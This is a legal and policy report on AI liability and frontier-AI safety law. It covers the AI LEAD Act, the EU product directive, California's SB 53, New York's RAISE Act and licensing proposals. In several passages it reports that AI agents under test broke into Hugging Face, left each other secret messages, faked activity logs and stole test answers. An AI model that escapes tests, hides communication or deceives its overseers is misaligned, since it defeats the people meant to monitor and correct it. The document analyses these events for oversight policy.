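The bill defines harm to include financial loss, damage to reputation and severe emotional distress, as well as death, injury and property damage. A person who lost only money would therefore have a better claim than under California's ordinary negligence rule. Businesses near the Aliso Canyon gas leak lost their case under that rule.

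A business that runs somebody else's AI system, which the bill calls a deployer, would be liable in the same way as the developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise a court would dismiss the deployer from the case as long as the developer was in court and able to pay. If the developer was insolvent or out of reach, the deployer could have to pay in its place. For example, an injured pupil could then seek compensation from a school that ran a chatbot from a company like Character Technologies. This would give businesses a reason to check a supplier's finances before choosing its model.

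The bill would also make contract terms unenforceable if they waived a claimant's rights, barred access to a court or procedure, or unreasonably limited liability. States could keep stronger protections. If a system broke an applicable safety rule, the court would have to treat it as defective, but obeying the rule would only be evidence in the developer's favour. Shavell recommended a similar relationship between regulation and liability in 1984.

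Families could sue under the Act over deaths that happened before it passed, because it would apply to every suit filed afterwards. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* warns that this raises questions of due process and fairness.

The bill would be harder to use when an AI system escapes from a test. The claimant must show that the product was defective "at the time of sale or distribution", and OpenAI had neither sold nor distributed the agents that broke into Hugging Face. A judge might read the phrase broadly, since the bill covers systems that a developer builds for its own use, but the drafters clearly had customers in mind.

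Supporters say the bill only extends ordinary law. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, says product liability and consumer law have covered everything from car brakes to aspirin. Hawley made the same argument about agents at a hearing in September 2026. He said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity, but that a company should be responsible if it recklessly made a product that crashed a hospital's emergency room (MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*).

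### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes software a product, whether customers install it or use it online, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. It excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book, and free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity.

Only individuals can claim, and they can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that they do not use for work. If an AI agent destroyed files, a family could claim for its photographs, but a company could not claim for its accounts. Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy are not grounds for a claim by themselves, though other laws may cover them.

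Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. According to its preamble, a company cannot escape liability by listing every possible side effect, and a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes. American law usually judges a product as it was when sold, but under the directive a manufacturer that controls its software after the sale is also liable for defects that come from later updates or from failing to supply a necessary update.

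The directive's rules on evidence could help people harmed by AI more than any of its other provisions. A claimant must first present enough facts to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence in an understandable form, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company does not comply, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

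Even if a company hands over everything, the evidence may be millions of pages of logs that nobody can interpret. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of the harm. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works. The company can still try to prove the opposite.

Developers still have a defence against liability if the most advanced scientific knowledge available at the time could not have revealed the defect. Frontier models often surprise the people who build them, so this defence may come up frequently. A member state can remove it for particular types of product if the public interest justifies doing so.

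The directive forbids any cap on what a company owes a victim, unlike the Price-Anderson Act. The 1985 directive it replaces allowed countries to cap a company's total liability for injuries caused by identical products, and Germany set its limit at €85 million. The new directive provides only for compensation, so a victim cannot use it to obtain punitive damages or stop a dangerous release.

The new EU Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and the old rules will continue to cover earlier products for about ten years, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Developers replace their models so often that the new rules should soon cover most models in use.

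Member states have to write the directive into their own laws, and some are late. Germany has made significant progress, while Spain was still at an early stage in October. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that, five days before the deadline, Ireland's government had said it would meet it but had published no draft law. Until national law puts the directive into effect, victims normally cannot enforce it against a private company. Britain has left the Union, but its Law Commission proposed in October that strict product liability should cover software and AI there too. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) expects the Law Commission's final report in late 2027.

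### The directive that the Commission dropped

The European Commission proposed a second measure in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure and presume in some cases that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's behaviour. Businesses as well as individuals could have used it, so it might have helped a European company whose servers an escaped agent had entered. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

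The 2026 break-ins revived the idea. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps that the withdrawal left and the case for a new European approach. The break-ins have raised the question of who is responsible for harm during testing, before a product reaches the market. The revised product directive does not fill that gap, because it exempts manufacturers that prove they never put the product on the market or into service.

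The centrist parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen disagree about whether to bring back the AI liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). A Green MEP responded to the argument that liability would harm innovation by saying that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative. Meanwhile, since 30 September, people harmed by an AI system in Italy have been able to use disclosure rules, a rebuttable presumption of causation and a direct claim against the company's insurer (Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*).

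### One attack under both texts

Suppose a man with no training in chemistry asks a frontier chatbot how to make a poison gas, follows its instructions, and releases the gas in a crowded station. He injures 5,000 people who have never used the chatbot. Their losses average 100,000 dollars or euros, 500 million in total, and the attacker has no money.

Existing American law lets bystanders sue over defective products, but it is a serious obstacle to their claims if a criminal used the product to cause the harm. In Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives (1998), victims of the Oklahoma City bombing sued companies connected with the fertiliser in the bomb. A federal appeals court rejected the claims because it considered the bombing a superseding cause, an independent act that breaks the link between a company's conduct and the harm. The court reasoned that the companies could not have foreseen the crime.

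An AI developer would be in a weaker position than the fertiliser companies. Frontier developers test whether their models can help with chemical weapons, and those that signed the White House Accord promised to monitor them for chemical threats, so they would struggle to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable. Courts may soon consider related questions. The widow of a man killed in the Florida State University shooting is suing OpenAI. In St. Clair v. X.AI, a woman is suing over a chatbot that altered photographs of her at other people's request, and the chatbot's maker is the only defendant. Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) notes that her complaint does not identify the users who wrote the prompts.

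Under the AI LEAD Act, each injured person could sue the developer. If the attacker had reached the model through another company's app, that company would normally have to pay only if the developer could not. The victims would have to prove that this kind of misuse was reasonably foreseeable and that a flaw in the model was a proximate cause of their injuries. They would also need evidence that the model made a difference, since the developer would argue that the attacker could have found the same instructions elsewhere.

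The bill does not define proximate cause or say whether a crime can count as foreseeable misuse. Judges would probably turn to the fertiliser cases, and victims could lose on causation, the issue that matters most to them. One added sentence would fix this by stating that a crime does not break the chain of causation if the developer should have guarded against it.

The developer could also try to reduce its share. The attacker would count as a deployer because he used the system himself, and the bill makes a developer and a deployer who both contributed to the harm "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Joint and several liability normally lets a victim collect everything from either defendant, so the phrase contradicts itself. If a jury blamed the attacker for 90 per cent of the harm, the developer would owe $500 million if liability were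 joint and several, but $50 million, or $10,000 per victim, if it were limited to the developer's portion.

The European directive is much clearer about the attacker. A company's liability does not fall because someone else's act contributed to the harm, so a developer with a defective product would owe the full €500 million. Under Germany's old cap, each victim would have received €17,000 on average. If the developer was outside the Union, victims could also sue the importer or the developer's authorised representative. The station's operator could not claim for its lost income.

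The victims would still have to prove that the chatbot was defective, which could be difficult. In VI v. KRONE-Verlag (2021), a woman injured her skin by following an Austrian newspaper's mistaken advice to leave grated horseradish on it for hours. The EU's top court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the fault lay in the advice. A developer would make the same argument about a chatbot's instructions. The victims' best reply is that the defect is the software's lack of safeguards, not the information it gave.

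The developer would also argue that product designers don't have to guard against murderers. The directive's preamble describes foreseeable use as the result of "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". But under the same preamble, software can be defective because hackers, who are also criminals, can exploit it. A court could reasonably apply that reasoning to a model that a poisoner can exploit. Evidence that the developer had broken the AI Act might also help the claimant, if the court treated the Act's duties for general-purpose models as product safety rules.

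A frontier company could pay for 5,000 injuries from its own funds, but neither text requires insurance, so the company could still be unable to pay the damages from a much larger attack.

### Shields and safe harbours

Other legislators want to limit developers' liability. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act, which would protect developers when doctors, lawyers, engineers and other professionals make errors using their products. According to PYMNTS, developers would qualify only if they published key design specifications and a model card, a document that describes a model's abilities and limits. According to the text on congress.wiki, the bill would override state claims but would not protect a developer that committed fraud or knowingly misrepresented its product.

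The reasoning resembles a rule for prescription drugs, under which a manufacturer that properly warns the doctor usually does not have to warn the patient. A professional with good information can judge when to trust a tool, and has insurance. But if a doctor reasonably relies on a model that misreads a scan, the doctor has not been negligent and the developer is immune, so the patient recovers nothing. Under the drug rule, a manufacturer can still be liable for a defective drug.

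State safe harbours protect companies that follow a recognised standard. In Texas, a company that substantially follows a federal risk-management framework has a defence if the attorney general sues under the state's AI statute, which took effect in January 2026. In California, a 2025 bill, SB 813, would have given developers a defence against personal-injury suits if a private body approved by the state had certified their models. Its supporters thought that developers would accept stricter standards in return for legal certainty. But certifiers might compete for customers by being lenient, and injured people could then lose their claims.

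SB 3444, a 2026 Illinois bill that OpenAI supported, would apply directly to the station attack. It would protect a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, if the developer had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The injured people would lose a negligence claim that might otherwise succeed. The RISE Act would not protect the developer here, because the attacker was not using the model for professional work.

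The usual argument for such protection is that liability would deter useful inventions. In an interview quoted by DT Next, Altman recently said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits. Even if he is right about the benefits, it does not follow that the people harmed should bear the losses. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected an exemption for AI companies in September 2026. Sacks and Ferguson also say that developers should answer for the damage they do, so the administration's dislike of regulation has not so far led it to support a general liability shield.

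### What the new Congress could pass

The AI LEAD Act is still in the Senate Judiciary Committee, and PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists its referral there as the last recorded action. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Durbin is retiring, so someone else will have to reintroduce it with Hawley.

Newer proposals address the break-ins more directly. In October, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would apply the federal hacking statute to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they had reason to know an agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Prosecutors would no longer have to prove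 that anyone at OpenAI wanted its agents to enter Hugging Face.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act in the same month. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A developer would be liable when its system caused harm through conduct that would be unlawful if a person did it (National Law Review, *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*). That rule fits the Hugging Face break-in very well but the station attack less well, because explaining some chemistry to a stranger is not usually illegal unless the person knows, or has reason to know, what the stranger intends.

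A New Jersey bill would treat chatbots as products and make their providers strictly liable, but only for injury "to a user", according to National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*. It would therefore not cover injuries to bystanders, such as the people in the station.

Democrats will control both chambers from January, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a liability bill would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 senators, including at least 11 Republicans, and the votes of about 30 House Republicans. Trahan intends to pursue her liability bill anyway, and Democrats could attach AI provisions to spending or defence bills that Congress has to pass. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment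 bank Raymond James, thinks a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition (Claims Journal, *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress*, 2026).

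## California's and New York's frontier AI safety laws

While liability bills have stalled in Congress, California and New York have passed laws that apply before anyone gets hurt, without requiring developers to get permission to release a model. Developers must write, publish, and follow a plan for managing the worst dangers, and report serious incidents to the state. Both laws are milder than a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

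### The bill that Newsom vetoed

SB 1047, written by the San Francisco state senator Scott Wiener, would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would take nearly four months to do that much computing. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required a developer, before training a model, to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. The developer would also have had to take "reasonable care to avoid producing" a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. It also meant mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure, or from acts by a model that would be crimes if a human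 committed them.

The duty in SB 1047 resembles ordinary negligence, but a negligence suit requires that somebody has already suffered a loss. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have sued for an injunction over a violation that "constitutes an imminent risk or threat to public safety". The bill also prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A state could therefore have gone to court to stop a release without stretching a consumer statute to cover research, as Arkansas is trying to do. The FTC is limited by the word "likely", which doesn't describe a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, but a judge could easily find that risk unreasonable.

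Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical", Mission Local (2026) reports. OpenAI's leaders also opposed the bill. In his veto message, Newsom objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security. He then convened a group of experts, whose report emphasized transparency. The law he signed a year later has the same computing threshold, so his objection also applies to that law.

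### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). AGORA, a database of AI laws, has the full text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Most of the law's duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

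Such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the company tests for dangerous abilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it secures its models against theft. It must also cover models the company uses only internally, including the risk that one gets around the company's oversight.

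A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

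The company must also publish a report on each new model, summarizing its risk assessments, "before, or concurrently with" the release. Officials may therefore learn of a danger at the same time as customers, and they have no power under the statute to block the release. Roughly every three months, the company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. It must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

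### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that the amendment replaced much of the original with California's wording. The final Act also lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protections that earlier drafts contained.

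New York kept a shorter deadline than California for reporting incidents, and it will have a specialised regulator, which California lacks. Pozza, Scott and White note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, can write rules under the Act. Large developers will pay for the office.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
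|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Models above 10^26 operations, with most duties for companies above $500 million in revenue | As in SB 53 |
| Harm in question | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage | As in SB 53 |
| What to publish | Safety protocol and yearly outside audit | Safety framework and a report on each new model | As in SB 53 |
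| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of training computation, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general, with rules from the new office |

### Fines and training budgets

SB 1047 would have capped fines for violations that caused or threatened harm at 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and at 30 percent for repeat violations. Every model trained from scratch that the bill covered would have cost more than $100 million, so the maximum fines for those models would have been at least $10 million and $30 million. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing, they would have been $100 million and $300 million. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, whatever the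 model cost. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was taking in that much revenue in under half an hour.

Legislators chose these low figures late in the process. Amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York's attorney general could originally have sought $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A court could impose a larger total fine by finding many violations, but it would need to find 100 to reach what SB 1047 allowed for one.

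A $1 million fine will not persuade a company to delay a valuable release, but the prospect of a lawsuit might. SB 53 leaves every other legal claim intact, so a plaintiff in a negligence case could show the jury that the developer ignored precautions it had published. If the damages claim is large, that evidence could cost the company far more than the fine.

SB 53 also has a gap for smaller companies, because its penalty clause applies only to large developers. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million must report incidents and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it faces no penalty under that clause for violating these duties. Young companies with one very capable model and little income are therefore exempt from the penalties, though they are the most likely to be unable to pay a court judgment.

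### What the laws add to consumer law

A developer can avoid a deception claim under consumer-protection law by promising nothing, but SB 53 requires the developers it covers to publish a safety framework. Failing to follow that framework is itself a violation, so the attorney general doesn't have to find a consumer who relied on it or prove that a reasonable customer would have cared. In press material, State Senator Wiener's office describes the law as codifying voluntary commitments so that companies compete on a "level playing field".

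The company still writes the framework. SB 53 requires it to define thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describe its safeguards, but sets no minimum for either, so a developer that sets a lenient threshold and keeps to it has complied. The developer can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could apparently raise a threshold, release a model that would have failed the old test, and only then publish its justification. It would have to avoid misleading anyone about its compliance in the meantime, and the sudden change would look bad in a later lawsuit.

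Vague wording in a safety framework has already caused a dispute. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that OpenAI's own safety framework required for a model with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. If a court accepted that kind of answer, developers would have an incentive to write ambiguous frameworks. SB 53 lets each company write its own rules, so it does not solve this problem, which the FTC also faces with carefully worded corporate promises.

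Nobody routinely checks whether developers comply with California's SB 53. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The employees best placed to give such tips, those whose job is to assess or manage safety risks, can sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting a danger. The developer then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Late amendments removed this protection for contractors.

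Only California's Attorney General can sue under SB 53, because civil penalties are available in an action "brought only by the Attorney General". Other plaintiffs might be able to sue over violations under the state's Unfair Competition Law. In Rose v. Bank of America (2013), California's supreme court let bank customers use that law to sue over breaches of a federal disclosure statute, even though Congress had repealed their right to sue under the statute itself. A plaintiff who lost money because a developer broke its framework could try the same approach, and could win an injunction but not a penalty. LASST is already using the Unfair Competition Law to enforce California's hacking statute against OpenAI. New York's Act gives private people no right to sue.

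### The break-ins that nobody had to report

SB 53 had been in force for about six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator who chaired the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

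Snow's reading follows from the definition of a critical safety incident. Three of its four categories require death, bodily injury, or catastrophic harm, and the break-in caused none of these. According to the Assembly analysis, the late amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm.

The remaining category is less clear. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get past controls or monitoring, "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI was running an evaluation, but one designed to measure hacking ability, not to elicit deception. The state could reasonably have argued that this was a reportable incident. OpenAI would have answered that stealing test answers did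 not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe.

Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack, and the bill's text mostly supports him. Its definition of a safety incident included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and a critical failure of technical controls, if either demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured. The 72-hour reporting period would have started once the developer knew enough to reasonably believe an incident had occurred. One OpenAI team had seen warning signs by late May, so a report might have been due more than a month before the break-in. But the bill's ban on dangerous uses had an exception for "reasonable evaluation", so it would not clearly have forbidden the tests.

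An auditor might have mattered as much as the deadline. SB 1047 would have required a yearly independent audit with access to unredacted material. In 2026, outsiders saw only what OpenAI agreed to show them. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. These limits excluded the May warning, which is the most important evidence of carelessness.

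This is a serious failing in a law justified mainly by the evidence it produces. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for building rules around "demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) similarly argues that governments don't yet know enough to write detailed rules, so companies should disclose what they know and officials should check it. Both arguments are reasonable, but they depend on officials hearing about near misses. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. By the office's own reading of the law, the first summary will not have to include the most instructive incident of 2026.

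OpenAI asked for a stronger law in August. It wants developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The Hugging Face attack fits that description almost exactly. Newsom has since ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents and signed two more bills on AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. On 18 November the state published recommendations for further laws, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

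No penalty case under SB 53 had become public by early December. California sued OpenAI in November, but the caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) cites two general laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute, and not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If any of those policies were part of its published framework, each breach would violate SB 53 and carry a penalty of up to $1 million, compared with $2,500 under the Unfair Competition Law. General law offers the state the injunction it mainly wants, which may explain the choice.

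When only one official can enforce a state's law, enforcement also depends on that official's willingness to act. The Los Angeles Times reports that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, but a future attorney general might hesitate to sue.

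### The federal attempt to override state laws

The Trump administration has been trying to stop states from passing such laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026). Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later.

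An executive order cannot cancel a state law, but under the Constitution a federal statute overrides state laws that conflict with it. The order therefore told the FTC to find such a conflict in Section 5. In July 2026 the agency proposed a policy statement on the accuracy of AI systems. The FTC reasons that AI companies lead users to expect answers aimed at what they asked for, so a company that secretly steers answers towards an ideological goal deceives them. Complying with a state law would not excuse the deception, and the FTC (2026) described a state law that requires it as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Its main example is a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. Both commissioners approved the proposal, and the public could comment until 31 July. No final version is known.

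In *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited* (2026), Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, had already explained why this would be difficult. Congress can displace state law by saying so or by taking over a whole field, as it did with nuclear safety, but the FTC Act does neither. The remaining ground is a direct conflict, in which a company cannot obey both laws. That is hard to show because courts presume that Congress did not intend to displace state law, and Section 5 is written in very general terms. Jung thinks the FTC would need a formal rule, which could take years.

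The proposal also weakens its own argument. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that a company can avoid liability by telling users prominently and truthfully what its model aims to do. A company in Colorado could therefore obey both governments by adjusting its model and disclosing the adjustment. The FTC might answer that state pressure makes hidden distortion more likely and so obstructs federal policy, but for that argument to succeed, courts would have to accept a broad reading of a statute that never mentions AI.

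Even if the theory succeeded against Colorado, it would barely affect SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Both laws require developers to describe their safety practices truthfully, and neither requires a model to give a particular answer. Section 5 also requires companies to be truthful if they choose to describe those practices.

The task force would have to find other grounds, and the Supreme Court has made it difficult to argue that a state law burdens interstate commerce. In National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023), it upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the farms affected were in other states. Free speech is a more promising ground. In X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech. California would answer that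 a plan for preventing a chemical attack concerns product safety, not a contested opinion. That is a good distinction, but no court is known to have tested it on SB 53.

Only Congress could clearly override these laws, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. In March 2026 the White House recommended a light federal framework that would displace existing and future state AI laws. A House bill, the American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act, would suspend many state AI laws for five years. California Attorney General Bonta has opposed three such federal attempts, and in September he and a bipartisan coalition of attorneys general asked Congress to regulate large AI models instead (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

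General consumer statutes and tort law are less exposed to this campaign than laws written for frontier AI, because the 2025 moratorium had an exception for laws that apply to every kind of business. This is a practical advantage of the tools Khan prefers.

Democrats are about to control Congress, so a ban on state AI laws with no federal standard in their place has little chance of passing. A compromise that made SB 53 the national standard and barred states from exceeding it is more plausible, and OpenAI has suggested that state laws could become the model for a national standard. ARI opposes using SB 53 this way. Under that compromise, unless Congress rewrote SB 53's definition of an incident, developers would not have to report a repeat of what happened with Hugging Face, and no state could require them to.

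## Proposals to license frontier AI

California and New York let a developer publish its risk report on the day it releases a model, and their officials cannot hold the model back. Under a licensing system, the developer could not release the model until a public authority had approved it. Licensing would also shift the burden of proof. A state that asks a judge to stop a release has to prove the danger, but a licensing authority could reject a model because its developer had not shown that the danger was small enough.

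### Limited liability and harm that nobody can repay

The economist Jeffrey Sachs argued for approval in advance in an October 2026 article for Common Dreams, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public at a valuation near $2 trillion. Sachs describes limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested, as a privilege that the state grants on the premise that the harm companies do to others is insured, regulated or otherwise compensated. When a chemical plant explodes, liability insurance, bonds, capital requirements and compensation funds can pay the victims. These tools work only if somebody can pay for the harm afterwards, and nobody can pay for extinction. He concludes that only regulation in advance works, although Trout's proposed fee on dangerous training runs would also apply beforehand.

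Suppose a pension fund buys $10 million of shares in an AI developer. The fund shares the profits if the company prospers, but if one of the company's models does $5 trillion of damage, the fund loses only its $10 million and the victims cannot claim the rest from it. Shareholders therefore have reason to favour gambles whose worst losses fall on other people. Abolishing limited liability would not solve the problem, because all American households together own about $180 trillion, less than a four-hundredth of the $80 quadrillion value of eight billion lives.

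Warning investors does not protect the public either. In Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*, John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia, explains that once regulators sign off on a company's risk disclosures, its liability for securities fraud is limited if disaster strikes. The disclosures thus protect the company from investors who chose to take the risk, without helping anyone else the disaster harms.

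Sachs wants the new Congress, within its first hundred days, to bar frontier developers from selling shares to the public without a federal licence. The licence would require independent evaluation before a model's release, and insurance and compensation funds in proportion to the plausible harm. Regulators could also pause training or deployment regardless of the company's contracts. Sachs worries about those contracts because Anthropic has reportedly committed to at least $518 billion of computing over the coming decade and cannot cancel about 80 per cent of it. Spread evenly, the part it cannot cancel comes to about $41 billion a year. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, put the company's August revenue at an annual rate of $65 billion, so a long pause would be very expensive.

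He would apply the rule to companies that are already public, such as Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet. But a developer that stayed private would escape the rule unless Congress licensed the work itself. Congress has passed no moratorium on such share offerings, and by 20 November Fortune was reporting on an $81 billion offering by Anthropic.

### The 2023 blueprint

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) contains many of the ideas in later bills. Its 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They argued that rules which apply only after release come too late, because dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, safeguards can fail, and copies can spread within days. In February 2023 Meta gave selected researchers the weights of its LLaMA model (the numbers learned in training). Within a week people had posted them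 on several websites, and a court order could not have recovered every copy.

The paper recommends that governments set up a process for writing safety standards and require developers to report what they are building, so that officials understand the industry. A regulator could then fine companies that broke the standards and require a licence for the most dangerous models.

Licensing a model for deployment would resemble approving a drug. The developer would submit tests of the model's dangerous abilities and of how well people can control it, and outside experts would also examine it. Depending on the results, the developer could release the model freely, release it with safeguards or not release it at all. The paper does not choose an agency, but it cites financial supervisors, who can withdraw a bank's licence. It suggests starting with models trained with very large amounts of computing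 power, and concedes that its definition is too imprecise for a statute.

Licensing could also cover development, since a thief can steal a model before release and companies use their models internally before the public does. American law has precedents. An experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before test flights, and most laboratories that hold especially dangerous germs and toxins must register, undergo security checks and accept inspections. Before a large training run, an AI developer might have to show that it had assessed the risks and could protect the model from theft.

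"Frontier AI Regulation," a 2023 paper, warned that licensing could overburden developers of the models then available. It proposed reserving licensing for activities with evidence of a large-scale danger, where weaker rules appear inadequate. The evidence of danger is now much stronger. In August 2026, Kahn reports, OpenAI said that its unreleased Astra model posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under its own safety framework. It is harder to show that weaker rules are inadequate, because California's SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and Congress has not enacted any.

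### What the bills would require

Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which falls just short of a licensing bill. It would cover any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that California uses. Developers would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over their code, training data and weights on request. Officials would run classified tests to estimate how likely a model was to escape control, deceive its operators or help an enemy build weapons. Nobody could release a covered model or publish its weights without complying.

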